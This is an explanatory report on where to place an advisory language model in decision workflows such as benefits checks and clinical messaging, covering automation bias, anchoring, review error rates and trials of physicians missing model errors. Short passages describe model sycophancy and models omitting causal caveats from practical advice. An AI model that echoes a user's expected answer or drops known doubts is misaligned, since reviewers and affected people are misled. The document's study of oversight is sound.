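# Where to place an advisory language model in a decision workflow

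## How a language model can advise on a decision

A decision workflow is the sequence of steps that takes a case from arrival to an outcome with consequences, like a diagnosis, a payment or a refusal. At each step, a person or software adds something, such as a fact from a document, a calculation, a judgment or a signature. Many organisations now use a language model (a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in ordinary prose) at one of these steps, while a person remains responsible for the outcome. A model used this way is an *advisory model*, and the person who sees its output and makes or approves the decision is the *reviewer*.

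The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. EDPS (2025) argues that oversight must be carefully structured around the system's limits and the way people respond to it. Much of that structure depends on where the model's output enters the workflow.

In a benefits office, a caseworker reads the application, pay slips and rental agreement, works out whether the household qualifies and for how much, and releases the payment. Some agencies add a check before paying. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes one for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. An experienced staff member reviews the caseworker's preliminary determination and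 sends back any case with an error for correction. In one state, these checks took under five minutes when staff looked only at income, and about seven and a half when they looked at more of the case. An office that handles 1,000 claims a week would need up to 83 hours a week for the income check, or about 125 for the broader one. States lack the staff to check every case, which is a large part of the appeal of a model that can read every file.

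### Advising and deciding

Researchers use an experimental set-up called the judge-advisor system to separate the judge, who makes the decision, from the advisor. In the version used in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a participant reads a profile of someone, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them and rates their own confidence. The participant then reads an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicts again. The AI advises only between the two predictions, and the participant, as the judge, is free to ignore it. The difference between the first and last answers shows how much the advice influenced the participant.

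*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions, similarly distinguishes predicting from deciding. Either the person or the model can predict, which means producing an answer to the task. Deciding means combining that answer with everything else known about the case and settling the outcome, and in the studies the person typically did this. By that standard, a caseworker who signs the model's letters without opening the files has not decided anything. This is *rubber-stamping*, or approving output without an examination that could have led to a different result.

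A reviewer also needs the means to reach a different result. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), intervening requires enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. A caseworker who sees the model's award but not the pay slips lacks that understanding, and one who needs a manager's permission to change the award may lack that control. The paper warns that such designs can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so.

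### Four choices that describe a placement

*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide range of design choices for human-AI decisions, from an organisation's goals to how it evaluates results. Four of these choices are enough to specify where an advisory model sits in a decision workflow.

Timing refers to whether the reviewer sees the model's output before or after forming a view. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls the two workflows AI-first and human-first. In the benefits office, an AI-first screen shows "award $412 a month" above the claim, while a human-first screen asks the caseworker for an amount before showing the model's. Asking for the person's own answer first is the usual form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they can rely on advice. Another form shows the advice only on request. Experimenters have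 concentrated on the AI-first workflow. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* counted 131 interaction sequences in the 105 articles it reviewed, of which 67 showed the AI's answer with the problem and 28 showed it after the person had given a first answer.

The second choice is what form the advice takes. A finished draft is the complete decision letter, ready to send. A recommendation with reasons gives an answer and argues for it. A comparison shows the model's answer beside the person's. A flag points to one possible problem, such as a wage on the pay slip that differs from the wage in the computer. A caseworker who gets a flag still has to decide the award, while one who gets a draft only has to check it. Advice can also provide information without an answer. In 16 of the 131 sequences, the AI supplied information that the person still had to interpret, such as a pregnant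 patient's risk category for diabetes, and 11 of those 16 involved tasks that required expertise.

An office's choice of advisory tool determines which cases the model reads, which cases a person reads, and which errors can be found. In the system that Chohlas-Wood proposes, a language model would compare the documents, the caseworker's entries and the calculation in every case, and a reviewer would look only at the discrepancies it flagged. The model could catch a mistyped wage but not income from a job that the applicant never disclosed, because nothing in the file points to it. Many states already use statistical risk models, which rank cases by the probability of an error. A high rank can hint at something missing from the documents, but it doesn't show the reviewer where to look.

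The last choice is the default, which is what happens if the person does nothing. An unexamined draft might go out at the end of the day or wait in a queue. Software can also favor acceptance by letting the person accept a draft with one click but requiring ten minutes of recalculation and a written justification to change it. Gaube and colleagues say that whether an intervention is feasible depends partly on the effort it takes, and note that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance.

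These choices lead to four main arrangements. In *draft-then-approve*, the model writes the complete output and the reviewer edits, accepts or rejects it. With a *second opinion*, the reviewer records a judgment first, then sees the model's answer and may revise. With an *independent second reader*, the model and the reviewer assess the same case without seeing each other's answers, and someone resolves disagreements in a separate step. In a *flagging-only* arrangement, the model produces a comment only when it finds a possible problem in the reviewer's work.

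| Arrangement | When the person sees the output | Form | Cases covered | If the person does nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-then-approve | Before forming a view | Finished draft | Usually all, for model and person alike | The model's answer stands, at once or after one click |
| Second opinion | After recording a judgment | Recommendation with reasons | All, or a chosen class such as refusals | The person's first answer stands |
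| Independent second reader | After both have answered | Comparison | Both read all chosen cases; disagreements get another look | Agreed answers stand; disagreements stay open |
| Flagging-only | After finishing the work, if at all | Flag | The model reads all; the person revisits the flagged ones | The person's answer stands |

These settings are typical, and an office can mix them, for example by using flags for routine renewals and second opinions for refusals. The default column matters most because it shows whose answer goes out when the reviewer is tired or hurried. That is the model's answer under draft-then-approve, and the reviewer's own under a second opinion or flagging-only.

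### Automation bias and anchoring

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from research on aviation. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* takes its formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can cause two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is following wrong advice, as when a draft has the wrong award and the caseworker pays it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a draft leaves out childcare costs that would raise a household's award and the caseworker never looks for them. A finished draft can lead to both, while flagging-only is exposed mainly to omission errors, since a reviewer can easily take the absence of a flag to mean that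 nothing is wrong.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation and other fields and attributed both kinds of error to how people allocate attention. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, examined the problem in clinical decision support, the software that advises doctors on matters such as diagnosis and prescribing. They reviewed 74 studies, and several of the remedies they list are placement choices, such as where advice appears on the screen and whether the software gives information instead of a recommendation. Both reviews predate generative AI, but they explain the errors by attention, workload and trust, which do not depend on how the software produces its advice. The tendency therefore very probably carries over to language models, though the size of the effect may differ.

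In the psychology of judgment, *anchoring* is the tendency for the first answer a person sees to influence their later judgment. It can happen without automation. Suppose the correct award is $350 and the model's draft has $412. A caseworker who distrusts the draft and recalculates may still settle on $390, because they resolve each uncertain item toward the draft's figure. The result is wrong even though the caseworker checked the draft and did not simply defer to it. When the model gives a second opinion instead, the caseworker's own answer comes first, and the risk is that they cling to it when the model is right.

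### How many errors remain after review

Three rates determine what review achieves. The first is the model's error rate, *e*. The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of wrong model outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The *wrong-override rate*, *o*, is the share of correct model outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. A wrong decision leaves the office either because the reviewer missed a model error or because the reviewer spoiled a correct output, so

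error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Reviewing a model's drafts is worthwhile only if it removes more errors than it adds. Suppose, for illustration, that the model drafts all 1,000 claims and gets 80 wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the wrong drafts corrects 32 and misses 48. If the same reviewer also wrongly overrides 1% of the 920 correct drafts, that adds about nine errors, and the office sends out about 57 wrong decisions. With a catch rate of 80%, the reviewer misses only 16 model errors and still adds about nine, for a total of about 25. A reviewer who approves every draft leaves all 80 errors in place. The reviewer's own mistakes make up about a sixth of the remaining errors at the 40% catch rate and more than a third at 80%.

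The rate at which a reviewer catches wrong drafts, *c*, and the rate at which they change correct ones, *o*, tend to move together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight using signal detection theory, which describes how observers tell a real signal from noise. In that theory, a reviewer who only becomes more suspicious will catch more wrong drafts but also change more correct ones. Raising *c* without raising *o* takes better evidence or more skill at reading it.

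A single catch rate can also hide where a reviewer fails. A reviewer may notice an error but not repair it, so one who notices half of the wrong drafts and repairs 80% of those has a catch rate of 40%. Some errors are easier to notice than others, so the same 40% could mean catching nearly every mistyped wage and none of the undisclosed jobs.

The formula starts from the model's output, so it fits draft-then-approve most directly. With a second opinion, the office must also record the reviewer's first answer to tell whether the advice corrected that answer or made it worse. When the model only flags errors, the initial errors are the person's. In a simulation, Chohlas-Wood assumes that the model flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that reviewers correct 80% of the errors flagged to them. If reviewers check every flag, they correct 64% of the visible errors and none of the invisible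 ones.

We cannot estimate *c* from an approval log, because a carefully examined draft and an unread one produce the same entry. In the food assistance programme, auditors address this problem by taking a random sample of cases, interviewing the households again and collecting new information. A cheaper method is to put a known mistake, called a *planted error*, into the review queue and see whether reviewers catch it.

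### What is different about language models

Many older decision aids return a score, a category or an alert, while a language model can also give reasons in confident prose. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, argues that fluent explanations make advice more credible, and that users have little basis for judging advice delivered in the same voice across many subjects unless they have their own checking procedure. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluency worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

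There is better evidence that asking for advice changes what the model writes. Okumura gave four models from mid-2026 six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models each pointed out this limit in 92% to 100% of their answers. When asked for practical advice on the same data, they did so in only 7% to 18%. Among practical prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only one answer in 200 included the caveat. A short follow-up asking the model to reconsider the causal relationship brought the caveat back in at least 71% of cases. Benefit claims rarely depend on this kind of causal inference, so these percentages do not apply to them. The result still matters when choosing what form the output should take, because a model that can state the doubt may leave it out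 of a recommendation with reasons, which is the kind of output a reviewer is likely to see.

Free text also gives reviewers more to check. A risk score is one number, while a decision letter might contain 20 separate statements about income, household members, dates and rules, any of which could be wrong. If errors occur independently and 8% of letters contain at least one, about one statement in 240 is wrong. Reviewers of 1,000 letters would then have to find about 83 wrong statements among 20,000, and nearly all of the wrong statements would be in letters that are otherwise correct. The flags that Chohlas-Wood proposes would narrow the search, since each would show the reviewer one discrepancy and the information needed to check it.

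Finally, a language model's answer can shift towards what the user seems to expect. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*, and the earlier work that Okumura summarises found it in several leading models. One likely cause is training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreeable answers more highly. If the caseworker asks for a second opinion by typing "I make it $390, do you agree?", the reply may partly echo that figure. To get a separate opinion, the office must have the model assess the claim before the prompt includes the caseworker's figure or any note that hints at it.

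## Why reviewers accept wrong output

A reviewer may approve a wrong output despite having the file, the authority and the time to correct it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this problem, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, or short written descriptions of patients. For each one, they could choose to open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. To measure the effect of wrong advice, the researchers gave half of the physicians the model's recommendations unaltered and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

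Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%.

The plain gap between those averages is 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The adjustment comes from a statistical model that accounts for other influences on the scores, typically things like a physician's experience and the difficulty of a case. With only 22 people in each group, chance can easily leave the groups uneven. The adjusted gap is larger than the plain one, which suggests that the physicians who got flawed advice would otherwise have done slightly better than the rest. If they would have scored 2.4 points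 higher on identical advice, for example, the errors lowered their scores by 11.6 + 2.4 = 14.0 points. The plain gap lies inside the interval, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment.

Both figures are averages over all six vignettes, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole shortfall came from the three with flawed advice, at about 23 points each. Some physicians never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial was small and the patients were fictitious, so the exact size of the drop is unlikely to hold elsewhere. But the task resembles much office work, in which a trained professional reads a written case, can easily get a fluent recommendation and remains responsible for the answer.

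Experiments with non-generative AI have found both larger and smaller effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, who told 27 radiologists that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each of 50 mammograms. The experimenters had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

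In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after inaccurate advice. That is close to the 6% to 11% in the older medical studies that Goddard and colleagues reviewed. The 7% is a share of all cases, including the many where the advice was good, so it does not mean that the experts caught 93% of the system's errors. On average, the advice made the experts more accurate.

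### Saved effort and borrowed confidence

Accepting an output usually takes less work than changing it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters by having 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them, copying the kinds of mistake language models had made on the same task. All the workers had to mark each figure as right or wrong, and half also had to type in the correct value for any they marked wrong.

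The workers who had to supply the correct value made fewer corrections. The extra effort led them to miss more of the wrong figures but also to reject fewer of the right ones, much as signal detection theory predicts when people demand stronger evidence before they object. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for the workers' characteristics. A benefits office that requires a written justification for every change to the model's award should expect both effects. Whether it gains depends on how often the model is wrong and how much worse a missed error is than a wrong change to a correct award. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person mark errors and another correct them, so that marking an error doesn't create more work for the person who marks it.

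The kind of error mattered far more than laziness, which explains only part of what these workers missed. They caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to understand the reporting rules to see the mistake. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, and workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds on average). Online workers have less training than caseworkers, but caseworkers also deal with rules they half remember, and a model's wrong reading of such a rule will be harder for them to catch than a wrong number.

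A reviewer who cannot check an answer may accept it because the system seems reliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) studied this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, and the physicians could have discovered this from the recoveries alone.

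In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, but the correct rating was 50 for both. Their own choices had helped to hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 48% of the rest, because fewer of the rest got the drug. To recognise that the label made no difference, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups.

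In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, which removed that source of confusion. Physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the drug at 67.6 and 47.2 even though it had no effect.

Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to a classification can be reasonable when nobody knows anything about the disease, and that doctors learn to follow established protocols. They also didn't tell the physicians whether anyone had tested the system, so the physicians could assume that someone had. The classifier was simulated and gave only a label, with no text. The result applies best to offices where reviewers see outcomes as well as advice, since it suggests that experience alone may not teach them that the advice is bad. For example, a caseworker who interviews only the applicants a model flags as doubtful will find most of the undisclosed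 income among them, even if the model does no better than chance.

It is less clear how a system earns this confidence. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and accuracy later fell sharply, but they did not test a version without that correct start. Beck and colleagues did vary the start, making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, but this had no measurable effect on how workers treated the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change what people already believe about AI.

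### Persuasive reasons and anchoring

The reasons a model gives for its answer could help a reviewer find a flaw or discourage them from looking for one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans. Some radiologists worked without a model, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: a single answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model. The gains from the single answer and the list were smaller, at 5.0 and 2.5 points, and could be due to chance.

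Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong diagnoses only partly support their interpretation that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's mistakes.

| What the radiologist saw | Followed the model when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong | Accuracy of the model's own diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 30.6% | 75% |
| List of five diagnoses | 80.0% | 65% for the first on the list |
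| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% | 80% |

Step-by-step reasoning protected radiologists far better than the list did, but no better than an almost bare answer. Part of its advantage arose because the model was right more often when prompted to reason in steps. The radiologists also followed its correct diagnoses somewhat more readily in this format. The step-by-step format kept its advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the model was right, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

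The result for lists is the more useful warning for anyone designing a form. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still followed it in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and in 80% if the explanation was wrong too. A list looks cautious because it allows for other answers, but Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named options seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. Newer models than GPT-4 make fewer mistakes on such cases, but a reviewer who gets a wrong list from one has the same difficulty.

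Earlier research had cast doubt on explanations as a safeguard. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians the output of a non-generative diagnostic model, sometimes with an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. The images did not undo the harm when the model was systematically biased. With a highlighted image, the clinician still has to work out whether the highlighted area justifies the diagnosis. Written reasons can be specific enough to check, for instance by naming the pay slip that a wage came from, but this helps only if the reviewer opens the pay slip.

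The pathology experiment shows anchoring well because the experts gave percentages, which can move part of the way towards the advice. Rosbach and colleagues estimated how much each final answer depended on the expert's earlier estimate and how much on the AI system's. The expert's own estimate had only slightly more influence. Time pressure increased the system's influence. It did not make experts abandon correct answers for wrong ones more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their final answers were further from the truth.

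Averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible, so a strong influence is not in itself a bias. Relying more on the system when hurried may also be sensible if haste makes a person's own estimate worse. The larger errors are better evidence of harm, because they show experts moving far towards wrong advice. More experienced pathologists relied on the system less, as did those who were confident in their unaided estimates. Confidence during the aided round, however, was associated with relying on it more. An office that asks reviewers how sure they are would therefore learn little about whether they had checked.

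### Whether the bias is peculiar to machines

*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the public registration of the Pakistani trial, treats "greater score disparities" as a sign of stronger automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to machine advice. A physician who hears a wrong opinion from a respected colleague will probably diagnose worse too, and nobody would call that automation bias.

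The objection is right about the design. Both groups in the trial got advice from ChatGPT, so comparing them measures the effect of the errors but not of the source. To separate the two, the researchers would need two more groups, one given the same sound advice and the other the same flawed advice, both told that it came from a human specialist. If the errors lowered scores by, say, 14 points when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT and 12 points when it was attributed to the specialist, only the two-point difference would be specific to the machine. Recording which other sources the physicians opened would also help show whether they searched less when they thought the advice came from a machine.

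*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with the same kind of human comparison, but on grading instead of diagnosis. The researchers showed Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told some that an AI had given the score and others that a person had. They independently varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. In an example that Silicon Canals describes, the marks for the parts of an exercise showed that the work deserved eight points, but the score beside it was five. All 1,339 participants were practising teachers, and the screen showed them what they needed to correct the score.

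The outcome was the grading fairness gap, the distance between a teacher's revised mark and a fair one. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the gap was 22% larger for harsh scores under the AI label, while the label made no significant difference for lenient scores. Stated attitudes were a poor guide to this behaviour. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers accepted the harsh scores despite saying they distrusted AI.

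These figures partly support both sides of the dispute. If the gap for a harsh score labelled as human is 100 units, the gap for the same score labelled as AI is 122, so about four fifths of the error under the AI label would have remained under a human one. The AI label increases the error only for harsh scores. This matters for a benefits office, where a wrongly harsh output means a household gets too little. Goulas and colleagues tested a labelled score, not a recommendation in a model's own prose, so the experiment doesn't show whether fluent text would widen the difference.

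A military experiment found less of a difference in how people respond to AI and human advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On average, the young people changed their answer 12.1% of the time after AI advice and 11.1% after an analyst's, and the cadets 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was significant. However, the original public sample of 9,000 adults of all ages did respond differently to the two sources. The percentages combine responses to good and bad advice, so they measure how much the source influences people, not how well people catch errors.

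On this evidence, most of the harm from wrong advice would occur with a human adviser too. So reminding caseworkers that AI makes mistakes can reduce only the smaller part of the harm, which comes from the machine's reputation. The larger part comes from seeing a wrong answer at all, and an office can reduce it by changing when reviewers see the advice.

### Reviewers who reject good advice

Not every reviewer defers, and some lose accuracy by ignoring a model that is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored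 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians gained little from access to the model, either because they prompted it poorly or because they did not accept its answers.

In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues report that the public sample rejected correct AI advice in 45% of the easier rounds and followed wrong advice in 9%. The figures for the cadets were 44% and 3.9%. At face value, people were several times more likely to trust the AI too little than too much. But the 45% is probably inflated. It comes from 1,592 rounds, which is close to the expected total of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people played five easier rounds each, with advice in 45% of them, or about 1,580 rounds). The count therefore seems to include many rounds in which a person already agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are sure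 of it rather than because they distrust the AI.

The emissions experiment has a clearer example of over-correction. One of its figures was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction between two ways of reporting electricity, and only 21% of workers left it alone. Missing knowledge can lead people to reject a right answer as well as to accept a wrong one. Workers with more negative attitudes to AI changed more of the correct figures than enthusiasts did, but they were more accurate overall because they also caught more errors. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which gave suspicious workers an advantage. In an office where the model is wrong 8% of the time, equally suspicious reviewers would have far more correct outputs to change by mistake.

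It is also unclear how common automation bias is among people doing their real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies of AI explanations and none in four others. All four studies without evidence of bias had experts working on tasks from their own field. Of the nine that found it, five used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the three that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker effects. The survey's explanation, that many participants had no incentive to check, fits the online experiments better than the trial in Pakistan, where the participants were physicians making diagnoses. But the physicians may also have had less incentive to check than usual, because the patients were fictitious and could not be harmed.

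Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians saw patients who had used a chatbot to prepare for the consultation. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians evidently did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale. But the analysis did not separate out cases in which the chatbot was wrong, and a comparison of all the notes could easily miss an occasional harmful error.

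### What training and warnings change

Everyone in the Pakistani trial had the 20 hours of training, so the trial cannot show whether training reduces automation bias, only that plenty remains after a course of that length. The West Point comparison is more encouraging. In rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after allowing for age, sex, background knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way, while this information made almost no difference to how often the public sample changed theirs.

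Military education may have taught the West Point cadets to resist wrong advice, but the academy selects its students, and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for group. If training did help, general practice making decisions under pressure may have mattered more than lessons about AI.

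Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge, a cue that steers people without restricting their choice, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They kept most of the earlier design, with AI-trained physicians, six vignettes and deliberate errors in three, but used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and gave the flawed recommendations to all 72 participants. Half of them also received the nudge, which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

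According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average falls below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three are completely confident, and orange in between. A red light therefore gives physicians new evidence about which recommendation to doubt, as well as a reminder to think, so it could raise the catch rate without raising the wrong-override rate.

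The overall score does not show whether physicians examined the doubtful cases more closely or simply obeyed the light. If they obeyed it, they would have replaced reliance on one automated cue with reliance on another. Cases where the light is wrong, such as a flawed recommendation with a green signal, would help show which happened. These cases may be more common in practice than in the trial, where researchers wrote the errors by hand. Other models can probably recognise those errors more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves. If an office's models all misread the same benefits rule, the caseworker would see a wrong award with a green light beside it, and would have less reason to check than if there were no light.

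## The model drafts and a person approves

When the model drafts and a person approves, the reviewer starts from a finished answer. The best-documented example is replying to patients' messages. Patients at many hospitals write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website connected to their medical record. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help clinicians answer.

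*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that 100 physicians used over 16 weeks in 2024 at a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands. When a message arrived, one model sorted it into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork). The category determined the prompt, which contained instructions, the patient's message and selected facts from the record, such as age, allergies, medications and future appointments. A stronger model, GPT-4, then wrote a complete reply. The physician saw the message and the draft together and chose whether to start from the draft or from an empty page. The physician could not send a draft without opening it first. The software logged when the physician viewed the message, started the reply and sent it.

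The selection of facts matters because a reviewer may assume that the draft reflects the whole file. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality of Generative* (Lee, 2025) describes a pilot at Ohio State University in which the model had the patient's medication list and recent test results only for clerical messages. For general messages, which include new symptoms, it had little more than the patient's name, age, allergies, pharmacy and appointments, so it could not have linked dizziness to a new blood pressure drug. The hospital limited the input because of privacy, cost and the time each request could take, and a benefits office would face the same pressures.

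Compulsory review, as in Groningen, means that someone has to open the draft, but software can't make them read it. An organisation that wants to check on its reviewers later needs to store the material the model received, the draft and the final text. If it keeps only the letter that went out, nobody can tell which sentences the model wrote or what information it had.

### From composing to proofreading

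A caseworker who writes a decision letter from scratch has to work out what it should cover, including who lives in the household, what each person earns and which costs count. When the caseworker reviews a draft instead, the draft already determines what is covered, and the caseworker considers whether each sentence is right. A careful reviewer can compare a false statement with the file, but to notice an omission, they have to think through what the letter should have said, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

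Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft said the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checked only whether the dietary advice was reasonable could have approved the draft.

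Such gaps were common in the drafts that Lee and a second physician reviewed at Ohio State. Among the general messages, 56 drafts conveyed information badly. Of these, 34 did not address what the patient needed to know, 21 were wrong about how the clinic worked, and 11 were simply wrong (a draft could have more than one fault). The tool ran on GPT-3.5, and current models make fewer plain mistakes. But *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tendency in later models. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special instructions did so in 2%. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. These models tended to give an answer where a clinician would have asked a question, which makes a draft look finished.

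### What physicians missed

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested how well physicians catch errors in such drafts. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it to a fictitious patient. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

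- a misspelled medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four. If caseworkers missed the same share of the 80 wrong drafts in the earlier example of 1,000 claims, about 53 would go out uncorrected.

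Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the message and left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer checked the substance, which makes edit records an unreliable measure of review.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians still called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use. An organisation that evaluated the tool by surveying its users would have concluded that it worked well.

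Two of the errors were false statements and two were omissions, but the results don't clearly show that omissions were harder to catch. Medical Economics reports that only five physicians noticed the missed diabetic emergency, and at most seven noticed any one of the others. Four errors and 20 people are too few to detect a modest difference. The error in the vaccination guidance was hard to catch for a different reason, because a reviewer had to know that the rules had changed.

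The study had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so we don't know how many would have missed the diabetic emergency without a draft. Some probably would have, but it is much less likely that 13 of 20 would have typed the same wrong medication name. The patients were fictitious, which may have made physicians less careful, but nearly a quarter of the drafts were faulty, which should have made them more likely to expect errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that the sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. The result fits the trials of automation bias described earlier, and the study is closer to ordinary office work than most of them because the whole task was editing and sending drafts.

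### What drafting saves

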